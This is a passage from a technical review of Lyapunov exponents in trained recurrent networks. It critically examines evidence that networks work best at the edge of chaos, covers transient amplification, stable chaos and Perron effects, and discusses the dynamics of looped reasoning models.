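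The threshold for calling an exponent "close to zero" depends on the length of the task. A continuous-time network that keeps generating a pattern without input always has a zero exponent, so it can't count as evidence that trained networks work best at the edge of chaos.

### From cellular automata to reservoir networks

The idea comes from cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. In 1988, Norman Packard used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and selects candidates, to find rules that could decide whether more than half of the cells were on at the start. He reported that the successful rules were concentrated near the transition between orderly and chaotic behaviour. Two years later, Christopher Langton argued more generally that this transition favours computation.

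Melanie Mitchell, Peter Hraber and James Crutchfield repeated Packard's experiment in 1993 and got a different result. Their best rules switched a cell on in roughly half of all possible neighbourhoods, well away from the transitions that Packard had identified. The task treats on and off symmetrically, so a rule that favours one of them makes mistakes. Good rules therefore shared a similar fraction for a reason unrelated to chaos, and trained networks could also share similar exponents for a reason unrelated to chaos.

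Researchers working on recurrent networks took up the idea in the 2000s. Nils Bertschinger and Thomas Natschläger (2004) fed random bits into random networks of on–off units and trained a linear readout to compute functions of the recent bits, such as whether the number of ones was odd. The networks did this well only near the boundary between shrinking and growing differences in their states. Robert Legenstein and Wolfgang Maass (2007) found that the edge of chaos predicted the best settings for models of spiking neurons quite well, but did not predict performance at other settings. They proposed measuring directly how well a network separates different inputs and generalises across similar ones. Joschka Boedecker and colleagues (2012) reported that reservoir networks stored and transferred the most information close to the edge of chaos.

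None of these three studies trained the recurrent weights. A readout from a random network can use only the memory that the random dynamics provide, which is often best just before the onset of chaos. Training the recurrent weights can instead build a specific memory, such as a stored bit or a shift register, whose exponents are strongly negative. So these studies don't show whether trained networks work best at the edge of chaos.

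### Largest exponent and loss in 60 LSTMs

Vogt and colleagues compared 60 LSTMs of 512 units, all trained to predict the next character of *War and Peace*, a text of about 3.2 million characters. Each network had a randomly chosen learning rate and dropout rate, but all had the same range of initial weights. They trained each network for 40 epochs and kept the version from the epoch with the lowest validation loss.

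They expected a single slow direction to be enough to carry information across many characters, so that λ1 would matter more than the rest of the spectrum. Networks with λ1 closer to zero did have a lower validation loss, and the overall shape of the spectrum was less strongly related to the loss. Vogt and colleagues later confirmed the pattern using accuracy instead of loss.

Their second task was to predict human movement from motion-capture recordings of basketball, soccer, walking and jumping. LSTMs of 256 units received 20 measurements per step and predicted the next 20. They trained networks with 30 different ranges of initial weights, from ±0.05 to ±0.5, and kept the learning rate and dropout fixed. On this task, the mean of all the exponents was the better predictor of loss, and networks with a higher mean tended to have a lower loss. They had expected this too, because the movement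 data vary in many dimensions.

They conclude that the relevant feature of the spectrum depends on the task. But the two experiments also varied different hyperparameters (settings chosen before training). Varying the range of the initial weights affects the whole spectrum from the start, so it could make the mean exponent informative on any task. To separate the two explanations, one would have to vary the same hyperparameters on both tasks.

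It is also doubtful that the best text networks were at the edge of chaos. Once λ1 had passed about −0.5 during training, further increases hardly affected the loss, and −0.5 is well short of the edge, since a small change shrinks to 0.7% of its size within ten characters. But these exponents leave out the LSTM's cells, so the complete networks may have been much closer to the edge, or even beyond it. The experiment shows that a higher λ1 went with a lower loss, up to a point, but not whether the best networks were at the edge of chaos.

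The spectra approached their final form early in training. For initial ranges from ±0.04 to ±0.5, the change from one epoch to the next shrank roughly in proportion to 1/epoch. Vogt and colleagues therefore suggest using the exponents to drop unpromising hyperparameters after a few epochs. This is harder with λ1, which was the better guide on the text but settled much more slowly than the mean exponent.

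### Predicting performance from the whole spectrum

If different tasks need different features of the spectrum, a program could learn which ones matter. Vogt, Zheng and Shlizerman (2022), in *Lyapunov-Guided Representation of Recurrent Neural Network Performance*, do this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Their method, AeLLE, trains the autoencoder to minimise

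‖Z − Ẑ‖² + α ‖T − T̂‖.

Z is the Lyapunov spectrum of a trained recurrent network, and Ẑ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. T is the network's best validation loss, and T̂ is a linear prediction of that loss from the autoencoder's compressed numbers. The weight α grows during training, so the autoencoder first learns to reconstruct spectra and then to predict losses. Finally, a threshold on the main direction of variation in the compressed numbers classifies each network as good or bad.

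They tested the method on three collections of networks. The first contained 1,200 FORCE networks trained to produce a sum of four sine waves, with different random weights and coupling strengths. The second contained 1,200 LSTMs trained on *War and Peace*, with 64 to 512 units and different ranges of initial weights. The third contained 1,600 networks of eight architectures, which received images of handwritten digits one row at a time.

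The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of good networks that a method finds with the share of its choices that are good. If half the networks are good, labelling them at random gives 0.5 and calling all of them good gives 0.67.

| | λ1 | Mean exponent | AeLLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves | 0.504 | 0.705 | 0.724 |
| Text | 0.859 | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Digits, eight architectures | 0.566 | 0.609 | 0.859 |

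The largest exponent was a good guide only on the text, where the mean exponent was almost as good. This collection, like the motion-capture experiment, varied the range of the initial weights. The result therefore strengthens the suspicion that the choice of hyperparameters, as well as the task, determines which statistic looks informative.

The digit networks show why λ1 fails as a guide to performance when architectures differ. Four architectures had nearly all their exponents close to zero, but one of them, the coupled oscillatory network, had about ten times the loss of the other three. A GRU was among the best networks with only about half of its exponents near zero. Having nearly all exponents near zero was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a low loss.

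AeLLE could also predict the final result from spectra computed early in training, or even before it. In this test, each method used the threshold that worked best on a separate set of digit networks:

| Training completed | λ1 | Mean exponent | AeLLE | Current loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.85 | – |
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

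The mean exponent's respectable scores are weak evidence that it can distinguish good networks from bad ones. Before training, it labelled nearly every network good, so it found 99% of the good ones, but only 56% of the networks it labelled good actually were. λ1 was more selective, finding 65% of the good networks, and 90% of those it labelled good were correct.

The current loss seems to score badly early in training because the comparison used the loss threshold for fully trained networks, which few networks had reached after one epoch. A threshold suited to each epoch would be fairer. AeLLE's success before training may also come partly from identifying the architecture. For example, no ordinary tanh network reached a low loss on this task, so a spectrum typical of that architecture already predicts a poor result. A comparison with a classifier given only the architecture and the range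 of the initial weights would be more informative.

### Does training move networks to the edge?

For the second version of the hypothesis, the most direct claim comes from Munigety, whose oscillator networks learned to recall a bit after a delay. He describes a "trilemma" between memory, stable gradients and rich dynamics, all of which depend on the damping γ. For a delay of H, the damping has to satisfy

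γ* ≤ γ ≤ (2/H) ln(1/ε).

Solving the forgetting-time formula for the damping γ gives the upper limit. The lower limit, γ*, is the damping at which λ1 crosses zero, because with less damping the network is chaotic and its gradients explode. As the delay grows, the upper limit falls until it is below γ* and no damping is suitable.

In untrained networks, λ1 fell steadily from 0.23 at a damping of 0.005 to −0.028 at 0.6, and crossed zero at 0.121. Munigety then trained networks on nine delays, with the damping free to change, and they ended up at these average values:

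| Delay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damping | 0.069 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.120 | 0.092 | 0.126 | 0.204 | 0.118 | 0.230 |

He concludes that training moves networks toward the edge of chaos. Four of the nine damping values are within 0.01 of the crossing, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The baseline networks, whose oscillators were frozen, had a damping of 0.077. If the trained networks started near that value, many of them moved little in 400 training steps. The two highest damping values also occurred at two of the three longest delays, where the need for memory should have lowered the damping.

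Another problem is that λ1 lies between 0 and −0.028 for every damping from 0.121 to 0.6, so a trained network could have almost any damping in that range and still appear to be near the edge. Munigety measured the crossing in untrained networks with a weak input, but training changes the masses and spring stiffnesses as well as the damping. One would have to compute the trained networks' own exponents to know where they ended up.

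On a harder task, in which the networks had to report the parity of several past bits, training moved the damping away from the edge. The damping rose so high that the networks forgot their inputs, and none did better than chance. Munigety regards this as consistent with his theory, since the task demands long memory and strong nonlinearity together, but it shows that training has no general tendency to bring λ1 to zero. Training also took the sampling networks of Terada and Toyoizumi past the edge into chaos.

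### Units that adapt to their input

A network might also have a mechanism that keeps it near the edge while it runs. Geadah, Horoi and colleagues (2024), in *Neural networks with optimized single-neuron adaptation uncover biologically plausible regularization*, trained networks of 400 units whose activation functions could change from step to step:

φ(x) = (1 − s) ln(1 + e^(nx))/n + s/(1 + e^(−nx)).

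The gain n sets how sharply a unit responds, and s sets how strongly it saturates. A small recurrent network attached to each unit adjusts both values according to the unit's recent input. These small networks all share the same weights, which are learned together with the main recurrent weights.

When every unit received a constant extra input, λ1 stayed several orders of magnitude closer to zero with adaptation than without it. The table compares how well networks with and without adaptation classified small photographs and handwritten digits, whose pixels arrived one by one in a scrambled order. In the noisy condition, the units also received strong random input during part of the sequence.

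| Accuracy | Digits | Digits with noise | Photographs | Photographs with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReLU units | 90.1% | 33.0% | 75.1% | 50.0% |
| Trained but fixed φ | 95.4% | 84.0% | 75.4% | 54.2% |
| Adaptive φ | 95.4% | 94.7% | 75.1% | 52.3% |

Adaptation made no difference to accuracy without noise. When the networks were tested with noise, which had not occurred in training, adaptation greatly improved accuracy on the digits but not on the photographs.

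We can't attribute even that benefit to λ1 alone. Adaptation also lowers the gain when the input is strong, which directly reduces how much noise each unit passes on. The reported exponents also describe only the main network, with n and s held at their settled values. Each controller has 50 state variables, so the full system has 20,000 more exponents that this calculation omits.

Geadah and colleagues also offer some evidence for the first version of the hypothesis. They trained networks from 85 starting combinations of n and s, using the same values for every unit in a network, and found that starting near the edge of chaos generally led to higher accuracy on the digits.

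### Heavy-tailed weights

Starting near the edge is easier if λ1 changes slowly with the coupling strength. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz, 2025) found this slow change in random networks where a few connections are extremely strong, as they are in the brain. For α < 2, the probability density of the network weights falls off as |x|^(−1−α) for large x, so a smaller α means more extreme weights. At α = 2, the distribution is Gaussian.

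To find where the silent state becomes unstable, they drew new weights at each step. The typical size of a small change is then multiplied at every step by

ξ = g ((1/N) Σ |z_j|^α)^(1/α),

where the z_j are random numbers from the same family of distributions. A change dies out if the average of ln ξ is negative and grows if it is positive, so the critical g is the value at which this average is zero. With heavy tails, a larger network is more likely to contain extreme values that dominate the sum, and the critical g falls roughly as 1/(ln N)^(1/α). At α = 1, going from 1,000 to 10,000 units lowers it by about a quarter.

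In simulations with fixed weights, λ1 rose more slowly with g near λ1 = 0 when the weight distribution had heavier tails, so the networks stayed near the edge of chaos over a wider range of g. But these networks also had fewer exponents near zero and a lower attractor dimension. At α = 0.5, λ1 usually stayed negative at every g.

Xie and colleagues did not train these networks or test them on tasks, so their results bear only on where training starts. Even there, heavy tails could help or hurt. They make it easier to start near the edge of chaos, but they leave fewer slow directions, which limits how much detail survives in an error signal.

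### Iterated self-attention

Recent evidence for the third version comes from a different kind of recurrent network. Self-attention, the central operation of transformers, updates each token's vector with a weighted mixture of the others. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, studied models that apply the same self-attention layer again and again:

X_{t+1} = norm(X_t + η (C + A(X_t))).

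X_t contains the vectors of all the tokens, C encodes the problem, A is the self-attention, and η is the step size. The function norm rescales each token's vector to a standard length, then multiplies its components by trained factors.

Models with a range of step sizes and weight sizes were tested on Sudoku puzzles. Only those with λ1 near zero reached high accuracy, and the best were slightly chaotic, with a λ1 of about 0.1. At this rate, a small difference between two states grows about fivefold over the 16 iterations used in training. Models whose weights guaranteed that an energy function always decreased had negative exponents and were less accurate.

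The comparison is suggestive, but the groups of models differed in more than λ1. Only models with the normalisation step reached high accuracy, and that step also brought their exponents close to zero. Normalisation could improve accuracy for some other reason, which would make the correlation a side effect. Similarly, the energy function requires symmetric weights, which restrict what a model can compute.

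Two experiments added a penalty during training. One penalty favoured an energy function, which made the dynamics more convergent and reduced accuracy. The other pulled the largest singular value of each weight matrix towards 1 and increased accuracy. Both penalties changed the weights in several ways at once, so the changes in accuracy may not be due to how close the networks were to the edge of chaos.

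### Tasks that favour stable networks

Thomas Carroll's 2020 paper *Do reservoir computers work best at the edge of chaos?* gives two examples in which performance fell as the reservoir approached the limit of stability. In one, the reservoir's state no longer followed reliably from its input, and in the other, the reservoir was a poor match for the problem. Carroll prefers the term "edge of stability" because many reservoirs become unstable there without becoming chaotic.

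Carroll's reservoirs had fixed recurrent weights, so one could object that training would have found a better network near the edge. For some tasks, however, we can calculate the best possible network. Suppose that a hidden signal keeps 90% of its value at each step and receives a random addition with variance 1. The network sees the signal plus measurement noise, also with variance 1, and has to estimate the signal's current value. If all the random terms are independent and Gaussian, the best estimator is a Kalman filter, which here is a network with one linear unit:

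h_t = 0.36 h_{t−1} + 0.60 y_t,

where y_t is the measurement. No network of any size can have a lower average squared error.

This unit's exponent is ln 0.36 ≈ −1.0, far inside the stable region. Its mean squared error is 0.60, compared with a signal variance of 5.3. With a recurrent weight of 0.99, the exponent would be −0.01, but the error would rise to 4.8 even with the best scaling of the output. The unit would then average over hundreds of old measurements that carry almost no information about the signal's present value.

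The best exponent is also well below −0.1, the rate at which the signal fades. Each new measurement is informative enough that the network should forget faster than the signal fades.

### Cause or by-product?

The same example shows how a long-memory task can produce an exponent near zero. If the signal keeps 99.9% of its value at each step, with smaller random additions so that its variance stays at 5.3, the best recurrent weight is now 0.90, with an exponent of −0.10. The best network retains old measurements longer because they remain relevant for more steps.

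Networks trained by gradient descent can follow the same pattern. In Engelken's delay tasks, the largest exponent after training was closer to zero when the delay was longer. This supports the idea that the task determines the exponent, but only for networks that store memory in slowly fading activity rather than by settling into one of several stable states.

In the experiment on *War and Peace*, however, all 60 networks had the same task, so something else must explain the differences between their exponents. The learning rate is an obvious candidate, since it ranged from 0.00055 to 0.00574 among the six networks that Vogt and colleagues describe individually. During training, λ1 rises while the loss falls, so a network that learns more slowly will have a lower λ1 and a higher loss at any given epoch, even if λ1 has no effect on the loss. Using the version of each network from its best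 epoch reduces this problem but doesn't remove it for networks that were still improving when training stopped.

Vogt and colleagues suggest that a λ1 closer to zero improves prediction by letting gradient information travel further back, but they say this "remains to be verified". Experiments that control the exponents give their explanation some support. When Dubinin and Effenberger fixed the exponents by design, the best value on the adding problem was closer to zero for longer sequences, and gradient flossing helped networks learn long delays. These results come from artificial tasks, and they mainly support the version of the hypothesis that concerns where training should start.

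One could test this explanation by shuffling the words of *War and Peace*, which preserves the spelling but removes the dependencies between words, and training LSTMs on the result with the same 60 combinations of learning rate and dropout. If long dependencies cause the exponents near zero, λ1 should be lower on the shuffled text. If λ1 is just as high and predicts the loss just as well, the hyperparameters are the more likely cause.

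## Does a negative largest exponent mean that disturbances die out?

If a network's inputs have fixed statistics, a negative largest exponent means that very small changes to its state eventually die out along almost every trajectory. But a small change can grow many times over before it shrinks, a larger one may never die out, and a lasting change in the input shifts the network's state for as long as it continues.

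### Growth before decay

Consider a linear network of two units whose recurrent matrix has 0.9 on the diagonal and 10 above it:

h_1(t) = 0.9 h_1(t−1) + 10 h_2(t−1), h_2(t) = 0.9 h_2(t−1).

The Jacobian is the same at every step and both its eigenvalues are 0.9, so both exponents are ln 0.9 ≈ −0.105. If we add 1 to the second unit, that disturbance shrinks by 10% per step, but at each step the first unit receives ten times the second unit's disturbance from the previous step. After n steps, the first unit is off by 10n × 0.9^(n−1). This error peaks at 38.7 at steps 9 and 10 and doesn't fall below 1 until step 63. Such temporary growth is usually called transient amplification.

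A finite-time exponent measures the growth over a set number of steps, n. Its formula, (1/n) ln σ_i(T_n), is that of the long-run exponent without the limit, so in general it depends on the starting state as well as on n. For this network, the largest finite-time exponent starts out positive and approaches −0.105 slowly:

| Steps | Greatest growth of any disturbance | Largest finite-time exponent |
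|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 2.31 |
| 10 | 38.7 | 0.37 |
| 30 | 14.1 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.030 | −0.035 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴² | −0.096 |

This network is linear and always returns to zero, so a positive finite-time exponent is not proof of chaos. Kuznetsov, Alexeeva and Leonov (2014) point out in *Invariance of Lyapunov exponents and Lyapunov dimension for regular and irregular linearizations* that researchers who compute exponents usually give no reason for their choice of run length.

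Amplification also depends on the scale used to measure each unit. If we measured the second unit on a scale a hundred times finer, a disturbance of 1 on that scale would never move the first unit by more than 0.39. The long-run exponents are the same on any such scale, so we can't use them to determine how much a disturbance grows before it decays.

### Crossing into another basin

The one-unit network h_t = tanh(2 h_{t−1}) returns to its stable state of 0.96 after any disturbance that leaves the state positive. A disturbance that makes the state negative moves the network into the basin of attraction of −0.96, the set of states that lead to −0.96. The boundary between the two basins is at 0, which cannot be determined from the exponent of −1.8.

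Transient amplification can carry even a small disturbance across such a boundary. Add a squared term to the first unit of the two-unit network:

h_1(t) = 0.9 h_1(t−1) + 10 h_2(t−1) + h_1(t−1)².

The Jacobian at zero is unchanged, and so are the exponents. While the second unit is at zero, the first returns to zero from any positive value below 0.1 and grows without limit from any value above it. A disturbance of 0.09 to the first unit therefore dies out, but a disturbance of 0.002 to the second unit pushes the first past 0.1 at the eighth step, and the network never returns to zero.

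### Stable chaos

In some networks of spiking neurons, this boundary is extremely close to the trajectory at all times. Monteforte and Wolf (2011), in *Reservoirs of Stability*, simulated up to 100,000 neurons that inhibit one another. Each neuron's voltage V follows

τ dV/dt = −V + I,

where τ is 10 milliseconds and I is the input. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, its voltage drops to zero, and about K other neurons receive an inhibitory pulse. A constant excitatory input keeps the network active. With K = 1,000 and an average rate of 10 spikes per second, the neurons fired irregularly, much as they do in the cortex.

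All the exponents were negative except the zero exponent for shifts in timing, even though the irregular firing looked chaotic. As K increased, the negative exponents approached −1/τ, or −100 per second, so a tiny disturbance died out about as fast as in a single unconnected neuron.

Monteforte and Wolf then removed one spike. The missing inhibition led to one extra spike elsewhere, and the average firing rate hardly changed. But the detailed pattern of activity diverged exponentially from the original at a rate of about 0.9Kν, where ν is the average firing rate. For the values above, that is 9,000 per second, so the difference grows 2.7-fold every 0.11 milliseconds. Physicists call this stable chaos, meaning irregular activity that is stable to infinitesimal changes but not to small finite ones.

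*Statistical mechanics of phase-space partitioning in large-scale spiking neuron circuits* (2017) links the divergence to pairs of nearly simultaneous spikes. Suppose one neuron inhibits another just before the second would have fired. A very small disturbance preserves this order and dies out. A slightly larger one lets the second neuron fire before the inhibition arrives, so its spike time jumps. A text generator that takes its own most probable word as its next input can diverge in a similar way when a disturbance changes which word is most probable.

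To find how large a disturbance the network can absorb, Monteforte and Wolf applied disturbances of many sizes ε in random directions. The probability that the trajectories diverged was

P(ε) = 1 − exp(−ε/ε_ft),

so 63% of disturbances of size ε_ft led to divergence, but only 1% of those a hundred times smaller. They picture the network's possible states as a tangle of "flux tubes" with a typical radius of ε_ft. Two trajectories in the same tube converge, while neighbouring tubes separate exponentially.

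The radius is proportional to 1/(√(KN) ν), where N is the number of neurons. A network with 100 times as many neurons, each with the same number of connections, has tubes a tenth as wide, though its exponents are the same. In the limit of infinite N, whether the network is stable depends on the order of the limits. It is stable if the disturbance shrinks to zero first, but if N goes to infinity first, any disturbance leads to divergence.

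The effect depends on how abruptly neurons fire. In the simulations in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits* (2024), where the spike onset is adjustable, the tubes narrow as the onset becomes more gradual and vanish at a critical value. *Transient chaotic dimensionality expansion by recurrent networks* (2020) also describes flux tubes in networks of on–off units, where a disturbance within a tube disappears instantly instead of decaying. A tanh network has no such abrupt events, so its boundaries are usually less dense. But the only way to find out how far away they are is to apply realistically sized disturbances and count how many die out.

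### Perron effects

Negative exponents don't always guarantee stability, even against infinitesimal changes. In 1892, Aleksandr Lyapunov proved that if all the exponents of a linearised system are negative, the original trajectory is stable, provided that the linearisation is "regular". Roughly, this means that the growth rates of lengths, areas and higher-dimensional volumes all settle to limits. In 1930, Oskar Perron showed with an example that this condition cannot be dropped. *Lyapunov exponents sign inversions (Perron effects) and chaos* reports that the linearised exponents in his example are negative, but almost all solutions that start nearby have positive exponents.

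A version of his example appears in Gennady Leonov and Nikolay Kuznetsov's 2007 survey of these effects. With one choice of constants, it is

dx/dt = −0.505 x,
dy/dt = (sin s + cos s − 1.01) y + x², with s = ln(t + 1).

Linearising around zero removes the x² term. The exponential rate for y does not settle to a single value over time, so we define each exponent as the highest rate that keeps recurring. The exponents of the linearised system are then −0.505 and −0.01. The variable y alternates between growth and decay in cycles, each about 535 times as long as the one before. In the linearised system, y decays so far in each cycle that the next period of growth cannot make up for it. In the full system, the x² term keeps adding a little to y, so growth restarts from a higher level. This raises the exponent of y to about 0.06 and makes the zero state unstable.

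Disturbances can fail to die out even when the exponents are strongly negative. In *Continual version of the Perron effect of change of values*, Izobov and Il'in (2017) proved that a two-dimensional system with this behavior exists for any choice of negative exponents, even if the nonlinear terms are of arbitrarily high order and so extremely small near zero.

But the example works only because its cycles keep getting longer, which cannot happen in a process with fixed statistics. *Hyperbolic Dynamical Systems* (2008) explains that Oseledets' theorem implies the regularity condition for almost every trajectory of such a process. Perron effects are therefore unlikely in a trained network whose inputs have fixed statistics, but they are possible for exceptional trajectories and for inputs whose statistics never settle.

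A stricter requirement rules them out. Over any n steps, wherever they begin on the trajectory, the Jacobian product must stretch no change by more than a factor of Cρⁿ, with fixed constants C and ρ < 1. Mathematicians call this a negative Sacker–Sell spectrum, and according to *The Bohl spectrum for nonautonomous differential equations* (2015), it implies that the nonlinear system is stable. The paper also gives a counterexample for a slightly weaker condition. A tanh network meets the strict requirement if it satisfies Jaeger's condition for the echo state property, that the largest singular value of V is below 1.

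### Changing one input, or all of them

If one input vector x_s is off by d, the state at that step is off by about diag(φ′)U d, and this error then grows or decays like any other error in the state.

When the input changes permanently, every step adds a new error to what remains of the old ones. For the linear unit h_t = 0.99 h_{t−1} + x_t, whose exponent is −0.01, raising every input by 0.01 eventually raises the state by 1. This shift never dies out, although the unit is stable. Transient amplification makes the shift larger. In the linear two-unit network, a permanent increase of 0.001 in the second unit's input eventually moves the first unit by 1, whereas the same increase would move a single unit with the same exponent of −0.105 by 0.01.

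A lasting change in the input can also remove the attractor. With a constant input of 0.5, the one-unit tanh network still has a negative stable state at −0.80, with an exponent of −0.34. If the input rises to 0.54, this state disappears and the unit switches to its positive state, where it stays even after the input returns to 0.5.

The exponents can change too. *Lyapunov spectra behavior for linear discrete-time systems under small perturbations* (Czornik, Makarov and colleagues, 2021) discusses linear systems whose matrices vary from step to step. In some of these, all the exponents are negative, but arbitrarily small changes to the matrices can make one positive. Mathematicians have an exact criterion for which systems are immune to this, but no general way to check whether a given system meets it. It is therefore safer to recompute the exponents after a lasting change of input than to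 assume they changed only slightly.

### Chaos on the way to an answer

Temporary instability is especially important for networks that run only until they reach an answer. Looped reasoning models, for example, repeatedly apply the same layers to a hidden state while the problem stays fixed, and they have reached an answer when the state stops changing. The usual calculation of Lyapunov exponents would discard the steps leading up to this as a warm-up period and return negative values for the final fixed point.

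Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, studied what happens before the models settle. Their main experiments used four models, each on a different task:

| Model | Task |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium Reasoners | Hard Sudoku puzzles |
| Fixed-Point Reasoning Models | 30 × 30 mazes |
| Parcae, a looped language model | Countdown: reach a target number by arithmetic |
| Tiny Recursive Model | ARC-AGI-1: visual puzzles |

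These models usually start from an arbitrary hidden state. For each problem, Lai and colleagues varied this state over a 200 × 200 grid on a randomly oriented plane and counted the loops until the decoded answer stopped changing. They kept only planes where at least 90% of the starting states led to the same answer. On hard problems, neighbouring starting states could still need very different numbers of loops, and maps of these numbers showed fractal patterns.

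They measured this complexity with basin entropy, which is the average entropy of the settling times within small boxes of the grid. Basin entropy increased strongly with the average number of loops a problem needed. This increase alone is limited evidence of fractals, because longer runs also allow a wider range of settling times.

A more direct test is how quickly uncertainty falls as the starting state becomes more precise. If f(ε) is the fraction of pairs of starting states a distance ε apart that settle at different times, a fractal has

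f(ε) ∝ ε^α, with α < 1.

For a smooth boundary, α is 1, and halving ε halves the uncertain fraction. If α is 0.1, halving ε reduces it by only 7%. Some of the models followed such a power law across scales. Others produced "slim" fractals, which look simpler at higher magnification. Their true boundaries have the dimension of an ordinary curve.

Lai and colleagues attribute the delays to saddle points, which are fixed points that attract the state along some directions and repel it along others. A trajectory can therefore approach a saddle, stay nearby for many loops and then leave. When they decoded the hidden states near saddles, they found almost-correct answers, such as Sudoku grids with a repeated digit or maze routes that ended in a dead end. Two starting states on either side of a boundary may pass a saddle differently and follow separate paths to the same solution.

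To locate these boundaries, they used the fast Lyapunov indicator, which astronomers developed to study asteroid orbits. At every loop, they compared the decoded state from each starting point with those from its nearest neighbours on the grid, and recorded the largest distance during the run. This version of the indicator is a distance, not a rate like a Lyapunov exponent, and it depends on the grid spacing. Its advantage is that it captures separations that later disappear. The model switched between candidate answers more often on problems with a higher indicator, but some correlation is expected because both measures come from the decoded answers.

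### A small transformer learns to leave wrong answers

The clearest link between temporary instability and a specific computation comes from a small looped transformer that Lai and colleagues trained. It had to solve eight linear equations in eight unknowns modulo 3, so each unknown is 0, 1 or 2 and there are 6,561 possible answers.

Early in training, the model had many stable fixed points, most of them wrong answers. The state moved smoothly to a nearby fixed point, and all the finite-time exponents were negative. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong answers lost stability and became saddles, so trajectories could leave them and reach the correct solution. The share of correct answers, the basin entropy and the number of unstable directions all rose abruptly at this point.

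Lai and colleagues then calculated the finite-time exponents separately for unknowns that follow by direct substitution and unknowns that require several steps of elimination. For example, if x = 2 and x + y = 0 modulo 3, substitution gives y = 1. If instead x + y = 0 and x + 2y = 1, one equation has to be subtracted from the other to find y. Positive finite-time exponents appeared only for the unknowns that required elimination.

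The two-unit linear network also has positive finite-time exponents, so these values alone don't establish transient chaos (chaotic motion that eventually ends). The fractal maps and the saddles make the case much stronger. But the experiment covers only one small model on one task, and the model's stability changed at the same time as it learned to solve the equations, so the experiment can't show which caused the other. It does show that a more stable model can perform worse. Before the change, disturbances died out because the model was settling on wrong answers.

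### Stable cycles and fixed points in looped language models

Larger looped models often settle quickly. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four of them on 256 school mathematics problems and compared each hidden state with the state after 128 loops. Three models approached a fixed point, while Ouro, with 1.4 billion parameters, kept drifting. In the models that settled, each layer in the loop had its own fixed point, so the state followed the same cycle through the layers on every pass.

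In untrained models, feeding the original input back in at each loop usually produced stable fixed points, while every design without this feature was unstable. This is partly because the linear part of the update copies the old state when there is no extra input. In three trained models that Blayney and colleagues converted from ordinary language models, the linear part had a spectral radius between 0.45 and 0.52. These values leave out the nonlinear part, so they don't by themselves show that the whole update has a negative exponent.

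Their results are compatible with transient chaos, because a run can be unstable at first and still end at a fixed point. They measured how close each run came to its end state, whereas Lai and colleagues compared runs from neighbouring starting states.

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, tried to enforce convergence in Ouro. Their method, STARS, varies the number of loops during training and adds a penalty on the Jacobian J. It takes a random vector, multiplies it by J, rescales the result to length 1 to get v, and penalises ‖Jv‖². The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

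| Loops | Ouro | Ouro with ordinary fine-tuning | Ouro with STARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.5% | 65.3% | 66.9% |
| 4 | 67.4% | 70.5% | 74.2% |
| 8 | 55.1% | 53.0% | 65.6% |

STARS improved accuracy at every depth and reduced the decline after four loops, but did not prevent it. Yang and colleagues describe the penalty as an estimate of the spectral radius, but multiplying a random vector by J once can give a very different number. For the two-unit matrix, if the random vector points along the second unit, ‖Jv‖ is about 1.8, twice the spectral radius of 0.9. The penalty therefore also discourages transient amplification, which may be part of why it helps.

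A model's answer can keep changing even when disturbances die out, because the hidden state may be on a stable cycle. In *Invariant-Measure Reasoners*, Inui, Konishi and Kawahara (2026) show a maze for which an Equilibrium Reasoner's state cycled while its answer alternated between right and wrong. They average the model's outputs over many steps instead of using only the last one. This made the answers more consistent and improved accuracy in many of their tests, without forcing the state to a fixed point.

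Near a solution, the exponents do predict how long a disturbance lasts. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, examined oscillations that shrink to r times their size with each loop. Their exponent in the forgetting-time formula is ln r, so at r = 0.95 a disturbance takes about 90 loops to fall to 1% of its original size. Park and Rusch removed the slowest oscillation in a Fixed-Point Reasoning Model once the state was close to the solution. The model gave the same answer and settled sooner, by about the number of loops predicted from the Jacobian at the solution. When they suppressed the oscillation before the answer had stabilised, performance fell.

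## Can the exponents show what a network computes?

A network's function is the relation between its inputs and its outputs. The Lyapunov spectrum describes only how small changes in the network's state grow or shrink, so either one can change while the other stays the same.

Networks with the same exponents can compute different things. Swapping the rows for 3 and 8 in the output matrix W of a handwritten-digit classifier makes it call every 3 an 8 and every 8 a 3. The states, Jacobians and exponents don't change, because W does not appear in the driven update. In a closed loop, W can enter the Jacobian through the product UW, but swapping the letters a and e in both the rows of W and the columns of U leaves this product unchanged. A text generator altered in this way keeps the same exponents but writes its old text with the two letters swapped.

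Adding a second network beside the digit classifier doesn't change the output if the two networks are unconnected and the second has readout weights of zero. But the spectrum then contains the exponents of both networks. A large random network in discrete time with a coupling strength of 2 is chaotic on its own, so adding one makes the combined λ1 positive and the enlarged classifier formally chaotic. The result is the same if the added units receive signals from the classifier, as long as they send none back.

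Trained networks are rarely divided so neatly, but their exponents are also only loosely related to what they compute. The networks of Clark, Bordelon and colleagues fitted one period of a sinusoid whether their activity was chaotic or cyclic. Laurent and von Brecht's chaos-free network predicted words almost as well as an LSTM.

### Changing the coordinates

Suppose that we describe a network by y = k(h) instead of h, where k is smooth and has a smooth inverse. A small change u in h becomes Dk(h)u in y, where Dk is the matrix of derivatives of k. The Jacobian product over t steps therefore becomes

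Dk(h_t) T_t Dk(h_0)⁻¹.

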